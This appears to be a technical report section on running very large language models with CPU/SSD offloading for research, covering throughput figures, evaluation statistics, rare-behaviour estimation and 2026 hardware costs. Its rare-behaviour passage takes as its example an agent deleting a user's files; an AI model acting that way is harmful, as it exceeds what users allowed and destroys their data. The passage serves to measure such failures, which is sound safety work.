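The figure of 450 answers a week is based on keeping the caches on the GPU. Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023) removed that limit with FlexGen, presented in *High-throughput Generative Inference of Large Language Models with a Single GPU*. They ran OPT-175B, a dense model from Meta with 325 GB of weights, on a machine with a 16 GB T4 GPU, 208 GB of CPU memory and an SSD that read about 2 GB/s.

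The other offloading programs of the time, Accelerate and DeepSpeed, finished one batch of texts before starting the next and kept the caches on the GPU. With OPT-175B they could handle at most two texts at once. FlexGen kept the caches in CPU memory or on disk and worked in blocks:

1. Load one layer and run the first 32 texts through it, then the next 32, until all 256 texts have passed through.
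2. Meanwhile, load the next layer, fetch the next group's cache and put away the previous group's.
3. After the last layer, every text has one new token. Return to the first layer and repeat.

With 512-token prompts and 32-token answers, FlexGen generated 0.69 tokens per second, against 0.01 for the other two programs. That speed is the total across many texts processed together, and each text received a new token only about every six minutes. At these speeds, FlexGen would produce about 13,000 such answers in a week, and each of the other programs fewer than 200. Storing the weights and caches in 4 bits let everything fit in CPU memory and raised FlexGen's speed to 1.12 tokens per second with 144 texts. It also changed the model slightly, raising its perplexity on one test text from 10.82 to 10.94.

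When Sheng and colleagues turned overlapping off to time each step, generation took 11,315 seconds, including 3,047 for reading the weights and 7,046 for reading the caches. With 256 texts in progress, the number of passes over the weights no longer mainly determined the running time. The CPU can reduce cache transfers by computing attention on the caches in its memory.

The team also used FlexGen to run seven parts of HELM, a suite of language-model benchmarks, on the same machine. This run used a 30-billion-parameter model, OPT-IML-30B, and took 21 hours for about 9,500 texts. Four of the seven parts show how the time depended on length:

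| Task | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Texts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra, multiple choice | 512 | 1 | 864 | 31 |
| Reasoning puzzles in plain language | 512 | 20 | 1,584 | 100 |
| Pattern matching | 256 | 50 | 1,584 | 118 |
| Summaries of news articles | 1,984 | 64 | 1,568 | 902 |

The summaries took 72% of the total time, though they were only 64 tokens long. The run showed that one cheap GPU could complete a real benchmark suite, but only with short answers and a model that would now count as small.

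FlexGen's idea would also help with Llama 405B. A machine with 1 TB of CPU memory has perhaps 150 GB left after loading the weights, enough for the caches of about 240 answers of 1,000 tokens. Moving those caches to the GPU adds three or four seconds to each pass. The weekly total would rise from 450 to about 4,000 answers, or from 5 to about 50 for answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. These totals assume a program that schedules the transfers as well as FlexGen does.

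No single program has replaced FlexGen. Park and Egger, in *CPU-GPU Workload Distribution during Throughput-Oriented LLM Inference on Single-GPU Systems*, found that data transfers took at least 70% of FlexGen's running time on OPT-30B. Giving more work to the CPU raised throughput by about 30% in most of their tests and by up to 105% on that model.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different schedule from FlexGen's, which sends a large batch through each layer in small groups, so that each expert receives only a few tokens at a time. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes attention in small groups where necessary but collects the whole batch before running the experts, and it splits the expert work between GPU and CPU. With 1,024 texts at a time, it was 3.4 to 7.1 times as fast as FlexGen and 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as another system, MoE-Lightning. It needs a server CPU with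 AMX, and the largest model tested was Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters.

For today's giant models, the practical successors to FlexGen are vLLM, which Yang and Armour used to run whole benchmarks on a GH200, and hybrid CPU–GPU programs such as KTransformers. Newer models also have much smaller caches, which eases the memory shortage that FlexGen was built to overcome.

### What a given number of answers can show

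Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 450 answers and a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45% to 55%.

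This interval rests on a normal approximation that fails for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 4 of 5 questions right, the interval runs from 45% to an impossible 115%. If it gets all 5 right, the interval has zero width.

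Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96% for 4 right out of 5, and from 57% to 100% for 5 out of 5. A week of long-reasoning answers from Llama 405B can therefore show little more than that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at a task.

Comparing two models takes more answers than measuring one. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be at least

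δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((V₁ + V₂) / n)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single score, p(1 − p), for the two models. With 450 answers from each model and scores near 50%, δ is 9.3 points. Near 90%, it is 5.6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference near 50% takes about 4,400 answers from each model, or almost ten weeks per model at 450 a week.

The next table applies these formulas to the four sample sizes achievable in a week of running Llama 405B. The last two columns are about rare behaviours.

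| Answers | How Llama 405B produces them in a week | 95% interval around 50% | Detectable difference | Highest plausible rate if none shows a behaviour | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 tokens each, caches on GPU | ±33 points | nearly all or nothing | 45% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 10,000 tokens each, caches in CPU memory | ±13 points | 28 points | 6% | 5% |
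| 450 | 1,000 tokens each, caches on GPU | ±4.6 points | 9.3 points | 0.7% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 tokens each, caches in CPU memory | ±1.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.07% | 98% |

All these figures assume independent questions. Many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about one passage. Qiu (2026) measured what this does to precision in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One hundred mathematics problems from 100 different templates gave a score with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. One hundred problems from 10 templates gave 9.2 points. The classical formula for this loss is

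effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates, so 450 answers spread over 45 such templates would be worth only about 59 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was under 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth only about 26 random ones.

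Reusing a passage for several questions saves little time in an offloaded run, because processing prompts is quick compared with generating answers. It is better to spread the questions over as many sources as possible. Qiu also found that public results from ten earlier systems, or even three, were enough to predict how much precision a typical new system would lose on the programming benchmark. A researcher can therefore use such results to check a planned evaluation before spending a week running it.

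### Behaviours too rare to appear

Safety researchers often look for behaviour that should almost never happen, such as an agent deleting a user's files. If none of n answers shows it, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A common upper limit is the rate r at which an empty sample would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

After 450 harmless answers, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as one in 150, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 450. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description, uses the same reasoning with a 10% chance, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3/n for n samples.

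If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand answers, 450 answers have a 36% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰) of containing at least one case. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 answers, or almost seven weeks of generation. A model with millions of users would show the same behaviour many times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each query's probability of producing a bad answer, instead of waiting for one to appear. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. These points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of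 ten of the true risk.

One version of the method suits offloading very well because it only measures the probability of a fixed output, such as one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single forward pass, since the model has to read the sentence but not generate it. For 900 queries of 120 tokens each, including the output, Llama 405B needs about 15 minutes of arithmetic. Jones and colleagues caution that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful harmful instructions, since it could express the same content in many other ways. The forecast also depends heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

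Importance sampling estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs by sampling texts from an altered model that misbehaves more often. The researcher weights each case of misbehaviour by p/q, where p is the text's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes a certain bad answer 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a case.

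*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering vectors to alter the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000. Steering barely slows an offloaded run, and the original model can compute p for all the finished texts in one pass.

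Yang and colleagues train the weights of the altered model instead. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But they tested it on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and training the weights of a giant model on one small machine isn't practical.

Importance sampling can also give an estimate that is too low, because the sample will probably miss any form of the bad behaviour that the altered model seldom produces. The ratio p/q is a product over all the tokens, so it becomes very unstable in long texts. Some methods still return an estimate of exactly zero in many runs. Such a run gives no positive evidence about the rate, so *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) counts how often this happens.

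### Which evaluations keep their sample size

The designs below differ mainly in how much text the model must generate. The numbers are for Llama 405B in CPU memory with 15 GB of cache on the GPU. The first two rows also assume 150-token questions.

| Design | Tokens written per item | Items per week |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed answer options from logits | 0 | about 500,000 |
| Short answers | 20 | about 125,000 |
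| Explanations, essays, ordinary chat answers | 1,000 | about 450 |
| Answers after long reasoning | 10,000 | about 5 |
| Agent tasks of 30 turns | 15,000 | about 1 |

A program can score a multiple-choice question by having the model read it once and comparing the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D". A thousand questions take about 20 minutes of arithmetic. The scores are also more precise than grades for sampled answers, because the program records the probability of the right answer instead of a single random choice. Miller calculates that if the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance by two thirds. A thousand questions scored this way then give the same precision as 3,000 questions with one sampled answer each.

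Short answers still allow more items than most benchmarks contain. The number falls steeply for longer texts, which need more passes through the model and larger caches.

Slow generation can also cause failures in agent tasks. A turn of 500 tokens takes four and a half hours, by which time a website may have ended the session or a command may have timed out. Researchers can avoid this with a simulated environment whose clock stops while the model writes, but one task a week gives too few results for more than a case study. A search for rare misbehaviour in long agent tasks requires both many samples and long outputs, and at this speed 3,000 tasks would take more than 50 years.

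Converting an evaluation to multiple choice and scoring it from logits can give different results from having the model generate text. The model may put most of its probability on a word such as "The" and very little on the four answer letters, in which case the ranking of the letters may mean little. Researchers should therefore record the total probability the options receive. Reasoning can also change the answer, which is why Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for evaluations without it. Scoring K3 immediately after the question tests it in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

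### Ways to save samples

Some questions are hard for every model, so giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question removes some of the variation due to difficulty. With one sampled answer per question, the gain can be small. If difficulty is evenly spread and correlates at 0.5 between the models, as Miller assumes in an example, using the same 450 questions lowers the detectable difference only from 9.3 to 8.5 points, because most of the remaining variation comes from the randomness of the answers. Scoring the same questions from logits lowers the detectable difference to 3.8 points.

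When the comparison model is small or already available online, the researcher can remove its share of the randomness by sampling many answers per question from it. In the same example, this lowers the detectable difference to 6.6 points without any more answers from the offloaded model. If the offloaded model does generate more answers, answering a new question lowers the detectable difference more than answering an old one a second time.

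Choosing the shared questions from an earlier run's failures biases the comparison. If a researcher tests a steered version only on questions that the original model got wrong, the steered version will look better even if the steering did nothing, because the original model got some of them wrong by chance.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers less random, but it doesn't solve the problem either. It changes what the evaluation measures, and it can make scores vary more between questions. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions that a model answers correctly two thirds of the time on average. Always taking the model's most likely answer raises the score to three quarters and increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

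**A chosen subset of a benchmark.** *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. On widely used ones such as MMLU and GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the questions could give results close to those of the full set. Many methods choose questions using earlier models' answers, so they assume that the same questions will be hard for the new model. According to the review, random sampling can do about as well when the new model differs greatly from the earlier ones. An offloaded model that a researcher has steered or partly disabled may well differ that much, so a random subset is safer.

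Some methods choose each question after seeing the previous answer. This works badly with offloading, because the model can no longer write 24 answers in the same passes. Choosing questions in large batches avoids most of this problem.

A better use of cheap information is to score every question from logits and then correct the result with a random sample of written answers:

estimate = average logit score on all questions + average of (written score − logit score) on the sample

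The survey describes similar corrections for automated judges, in which people check a small sample. The correction for logit scoring removes its bias if the researcher chose the sample at random. If the difference between the logit and written scores has half the variance of the written scores, 450 written answers with the correction give as precise an estimate as almost 900 without it. If the two scores are unrelated, the correction only adds noise, which a small pilot would reveal.

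**Stopping early.** When a run produces 24 answers every nine hours, a researcher may want to check each batch and stop once the result seems clear. Doing so makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Each look is another chance to mistake noise for a finding, as Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. With five planned looks, a standard version of this method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96.

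On a leaderboard of models that process images and text, Arviv and colleagues could stop after about a fifth of the questions if they accepted an interval of ±2.5 points. The full set had thousands of questions, so stopping early would save far fewer answers in an evaluation limited to 450. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. Bayesian methods also permit repeated checks, but according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), adaptive choice of questions or changes in the model during the run can invalidate the stopping decision.

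Two mistakes are especially easy to make when runs are slow. The first is to stop as soon as the normal confidence interval is narrow enough. If all 24 answers in the first batch are right, that interval has zero width and the run stops, even though the Wilson interval still extends from 86% to 100%. The second is to stop at a fixed time and count only the finished answers. Short answers finish first, and a model tends to write more on hard questions, so this can make the model look better than it is. The researcher should let every answer that has started continue until it ends or reaches a length limit set in advance.

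**Drafting with a small model.** A small model on the GPU can draft k tokens for the large model to check in one pass. If each guess is right with probability a, independently of the others, the pass yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 8, that is 4.3 tokens per pass, which could turn 450 answers a week into about 1,900 if memory has room for the small model.

Zhuge, Xu and colleagues (2025) built this into an offloading program, *SpecOffload*, which divides the texts into two batches so that the small model can draft for one while the large model checks the other. On a 24 GB RTX 4090 with the weights in CPU memory, Mixtral-8x22B (141 billion parameters) generated 5.9 tokens per second, compared with 1.7 without drafting. SpecOffload was about 2.5 times as fast as FlexGen. On a machine with too little CPU memory, where some weights had to be read from disk,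 its speed fell to only 29% of its previous level.

Drafting helps less when experts stream from an SSD, since checking more tokens means reading more experts. In Amankulov and Mamatin's measurements, ten neighbouring tokens used 3.6 times as many experts as one. If K3 behaves similarly, a pass that yields 4.3 tokens takes about three and a half times as long as a pass that yields one, so drafting speeds up generation by only about a quarter. An exact check introduces no bias, but a looser rule that accepts plausible guesses would bias the text towards the small model's style and mistakes.

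If an online service runs the same model and returns its full reasoning, a researcher can generate long texts there and process them with the offloaded copy. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, 450 texts of 10,000 tokens cost about $68. The arithmetic for processing them takes less than three hours on a GPU that sustains 100 TFLOP/s. Generating them locally with the weights on an SSD would take at least six weeks, even with 256 texts generated at once. The texts are a real sample of the model's behaviour, and the researcher can record activations at every step.

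The service may add hidden instructions, filter some answers or run a more heavily quantized version. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probabilities the offloaded copy gives to the service's tokens with those it gives to a few texts it generated itself. Using reasoning written by a different model is riskier, because the offloaded model may respond to it in ways it never would to its own.

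Borrowed reasoning also can't show the full effect of an intervention, because the text was written without steering and a steered model might have reasoned differently from the first sentence onward. The researcher can let the steered model continue from a chosen point and write only the last 200 tokens, which takes 200 passes instead of 10,000, but this shows only how steering changes the ending.

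## Deciding whether to offload, and what to report

Instead of offloading a giant model to study its internals, a researcher can rent a machine with enough GPU memory for a few hours, use a hosted service that gives access to the model's activations, or study a smaller model from the same family. Renting has become more attractive over the past year because the CPU memory that offloading often needs has become very expensive.

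### What memory costs in 2026

Llama 3.1 405B needs a machine with about 1 TB of CPU memory, for example sixteen 64 GB server modules. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, reported a contract price of $927 per module at the end of March and expected it to rise to as much as $1,500 in the third quarter, or $24,000 for sixteen. Contract prices are for large customers, so someone buying a single machine may pay much more. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) listed the same module in February at $820–950 on contract but $2,200–2,500 on the open market.

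The $24,000 of memory would have cost between $5,000 and $6,000 in 2025 if server module prices have since risen about as much as other memory prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the type of chip in CPU memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. Consumer memory prices rose by a similar amount, with a median increase of 323% between October 2025 and October 2026, according to MemRadar's *Crucial 96GB DDR5 5600MHz Laptop Price Tracker*.

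DRAM prices could take a long time to fall. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, followed by smaller rises totaling 8–31% over 2027. AMD's *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026* also warns of long delivery times.

Some people hope to avoid these prices by buying older, used memory. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's model page, a user proposed running Kimi K3 on a used server with 1.5 TB of DDR4 memory for $6,230–9,150. Nobody had built it, and another user replied that a 128 GB DDR4 module costs about $1,800, which would bring the memory alone to $21,600. The design also keeps all the non-expert weights on two GPUs with 64 GB in total, but K3's always-used weights take up about 110 GB.

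SSDs are getting more expensive too. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that contract prices for NAND flash, the chips in an SSD, will rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter. But a 2 TB drive still costs a small fraction of the price of a terabyte of server memory, and it works just as well when the model is reading large batches of prompts. The patching experiment with 2,520 runs on Llama 405B takes seven minutes whether the weights are in memory or on an SSD. Expensive memory therefore mainly weakens the case for generating text with offloaded weights.

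### A break-even calculation

The same patching experiment is a useful test of whether to buy or rent. A machine with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for all of Llama 405B in 16-bit form. The experiment would take a few minutes at most, but the researcher also has to download the weights, load them and fix mistakes, so two hours is a reasonable allowance. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $6.88 per H200 per hour on 28 November, so the session would cost about $110.

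A server with 1 TB of memory costs at least $30,000, assuming $6,000 for everything except the memory. If it draws 1 kW and electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, two hours of use cost $0.40. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after

30,000 / (110 − 0.40) ≈ 270 sessions

The break-even point depends heavily on the rental price. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, gave a median H200 price of $4.29 per hour in September, which would raise the break-even point to about 440 sessions. JarvisLabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives $10 or more per hour for the largest cloud companies, which would lower it to about 190 or fewer. If the researcher can later sell the server for half its price, all these break-even points halve.

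A rented machine with one H100 and a terabyte of local disk can also run the same experiment with offloading. The disk only has to deliver 2 GB/s to keep up with seven minutes of arithmetic. An H100 rents for $2.95 per hour in EconoTimes' November figures, though an individual may pay closer to $3.53, the median advertised price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

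| Where the experiment runs | Purchase price | Cost of a two-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| Own server, weights in CPU memory | $30,000 or more | $0.40 |
| Own desktop, weights on an SSD | about $6,000 | $0.20 |
| Rented machine with eight H200s | none | $110 |
| Rented H100, weights on its disk | none | $6–7, plus any storage fee |

The desktop's price is a rough assumption that includes 128 GB of memory, which MemRadar lists at $2,320. The desktop would pay for itself after replacing about 55 sessions on the eight-GPU machine, or about a thousand on the single H100. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to buy hardware for studies that only read prompts. A researcher who already owns a suitable desktop needs to buy only a drive.

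Offloading is less attractive for generating text. Writing 450 answers of 1,000 tokens with Llama 405B takes a week on the offloaded server and uses about $34 of electricity. The rented eight-GPU machine has about 300 GB left for the KV caches and should finish the work well within the two-hour session. Even someone who already owns the server would save only about $76 by waiting a week.

Guides to running K3 often make renting look much more expensive because they assume continuous use. Featherless calculates a price of about $50,100 a month for sixteen H200s. The 1.56 TB model needs at least twelve, and cloud companies usually rent them in groups of eight. At the same rate, two hours cost $137. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, can also hold K3 and cost about $87 per hour at the November price.

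However, the machine may not be available when the researcher wants it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes "almost no availability" in early 2026, and JarvisLabs warns that a GPU listed as available often has a waiting list.

### Hosted access through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free research service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large models on its own GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which sends it to the server as a list of operations to carry out inside the model. Many people can share one loaded copy of a model. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users can examine and change every step of a model's computation, and the same code runs locally or remotely. This makes it easy to develop an experiment on a small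 model at home and then run it on a large one through NDIF.

NDIF offers few giant models. In June 2026, its *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means NDIF has to load them first. NDIF's largest machine has eight H200s, which can't hold 405B and R1 together, or K3 even by itself. NDIF also offers to load other models on request (*Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*), so it might be able to host a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The selection changes, and NDIF's status page lists the current models.

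NDIF users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. lmprobe can collect activations through NDIF and save them locally, but its *Remote Execution* warns that the developers haven't fully tested this mode. NDIF is still the obvious place to start for eligible researchers who want to study Llama 405B or R1.

### Using a smaller model

Most interpretability researchers already study smaller models. *NDIF*, an abstract by the service's developers, reports a survey of 184 recent studies whose models scored 40% below the leading systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This gap matters if the behaviour of interest appears only in the most capable models, as some work on evaluation awareness suggests, but it matters less for a question such as how a model recalls a state's capital.

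A smaller model from the same family is most useful for developing the experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 160 GB and fits on a single rented B300, so a researcher can use it to find badly matched prompts and programming errors before moving to V4-Pro. Finding the same effect in both models would also support a more general claim than finding it in only one.

### Comparing the options

The next table applies to researchers who already have a machine for offloading. On a 100 Mbit/s home connection, Llama 405B takes 18 hours to download and K3 takes 35.

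| | Offloading at home | Rented eight-GPU machine | NDIF | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first run | One or two days | An hour, or much longer in a shortage | Registration, then perhaps loading | Minutes to hours |
| Access to internals | Full, with a suitable program | Full | Full, through NNsight | Full |
| Privacy | Text stays at home | Text goes to the rental company's machine | Text goes to a shared service | Text can stay at home |
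| Exact weights | Any published version | Any published version | Versions NDIF can load | A different model |
| Revisions of a patching study in a month | Dozens | Dozens, at up to $110 each | Probably dozens | Dozens |
| Revisions of a 450-answer study in a month | 4 | Dozens, at about $110 each | Depends on demand | Dozens |

Offloading at home is the best choice for confidential text, such as private transcripts that a researcher can't send to another company. It also suits people who can't get a US collaborator or the money to rent a machine. Renting is nearly always better for a study that needs hundreds of long answers.

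### Is the method worth having?

Supporters see offloading as a way for people without a cluster to examine the strongest open models themselves. NNsight's developers made a similar case for hosted access in the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, arguing that renting machines for 500-billion-parameter models would be "exorbitant and complex" for most people. Renting them for a few hours is now affordable, but setting up several GPUs is still complicated, and not everyone can use NDIF.

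Some people who build such systems at home get useful speeds. In the discussion of the DDR4 server, a user reported spending about $5,000 on two used servers with a combined 512 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated about 15 tokens per second without a GPU, although compressing it to roughly 2 bits per weight made it a different model from the published one. Even Featherless, which sells the alternative, calls running K3 from CPU memory "fine for batch jobs you can leave overnight".

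In another discussion on Moonshot AI's page, one user wrote that there is "basically no point" in streaming K3 from an SSD, because reasoning takes too long at such speeds and turning it off makes the model less capable. The user also expected reading a prompt to be about as slow as writing an answer, which WARP's slow prompt reading on a laptop supports. The objection is right about chatting and agent tasks, but it doesn't apply to most circuit and probe studies, because layer-by-layer batching on a decent GPU makes prompt reading fast.

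For research, a bigger worry is that people don't repeat or improve slow experiments. If one attempt takes a week, a researcher who notices on the last day that a control is missing has a strong reason not to add it. Weak claims can also spread before anyone tests them properly, as Claude's claim about the 2-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B did.

Slowness should hinder replication by others less, because they don't have to use the same hardware. If the original study says exactly which model it ran, anyone can download the weights and repeat a week of offloaded generation in one session on a rented, faster machine. Offloading therefore seems a reasonable way to get a first result if someone can check it on faster hardware.

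No published safety or interpretability study seems to have relied on offloading to study a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Yang and Armour's benchmark runs on the GH200 come closest, but those were about energy use. By comparison, NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, though many may be about small models. Some researchers may have used offloading without reporting it, because Accelerate turns it on automatically when a model doesn't fit on the GPU.

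### What to report

Researchers should describe the offloaded run in enough detail for others to repeat it on different hardware. They should also publish the token IDs of every prompt and answer, so that others can record activations on the same text without generating it again. For 450 answers of 1,000 tokens, the IDs take up about 2 MB.

Researchers especially need to report whether speed determined the sample size. If they planned to collect 512 answers but stopped at 256 because the machine was slow, failing to find an effect may only mean that the sample was too small. The checklist describes an imaginary study of K3, but readers can use its last column to judge any study.

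| What to report | Example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights and number format | Repository, revision and file hashes; experts in 4 bits, other weights in 16 | Only the model's name, or a converted file with no link to the original |
| Experts used per token | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | A lower number than the published design, or none given |
| Where the computation ran | Program and version; weights on an SSD, all arithmetic on one GPU | Only the type of computer |
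| Check against a reference | Logits on 40 prompts, compared with the published weights on a rented server | Only benchmark scores or samples of fluent text |
| Prompts and samples, planned and completed | 300 of 300 prompt pairs; 256 of 512 answers | Only the completed number |
| Hours used | 2 for prompts, 60 for answers, 15 for failed runs | No failed runs or running times |
| Whether speed determined the sample size | Yes, the other 256 answers would have taken another 60 hours | A small sample with no explanation |
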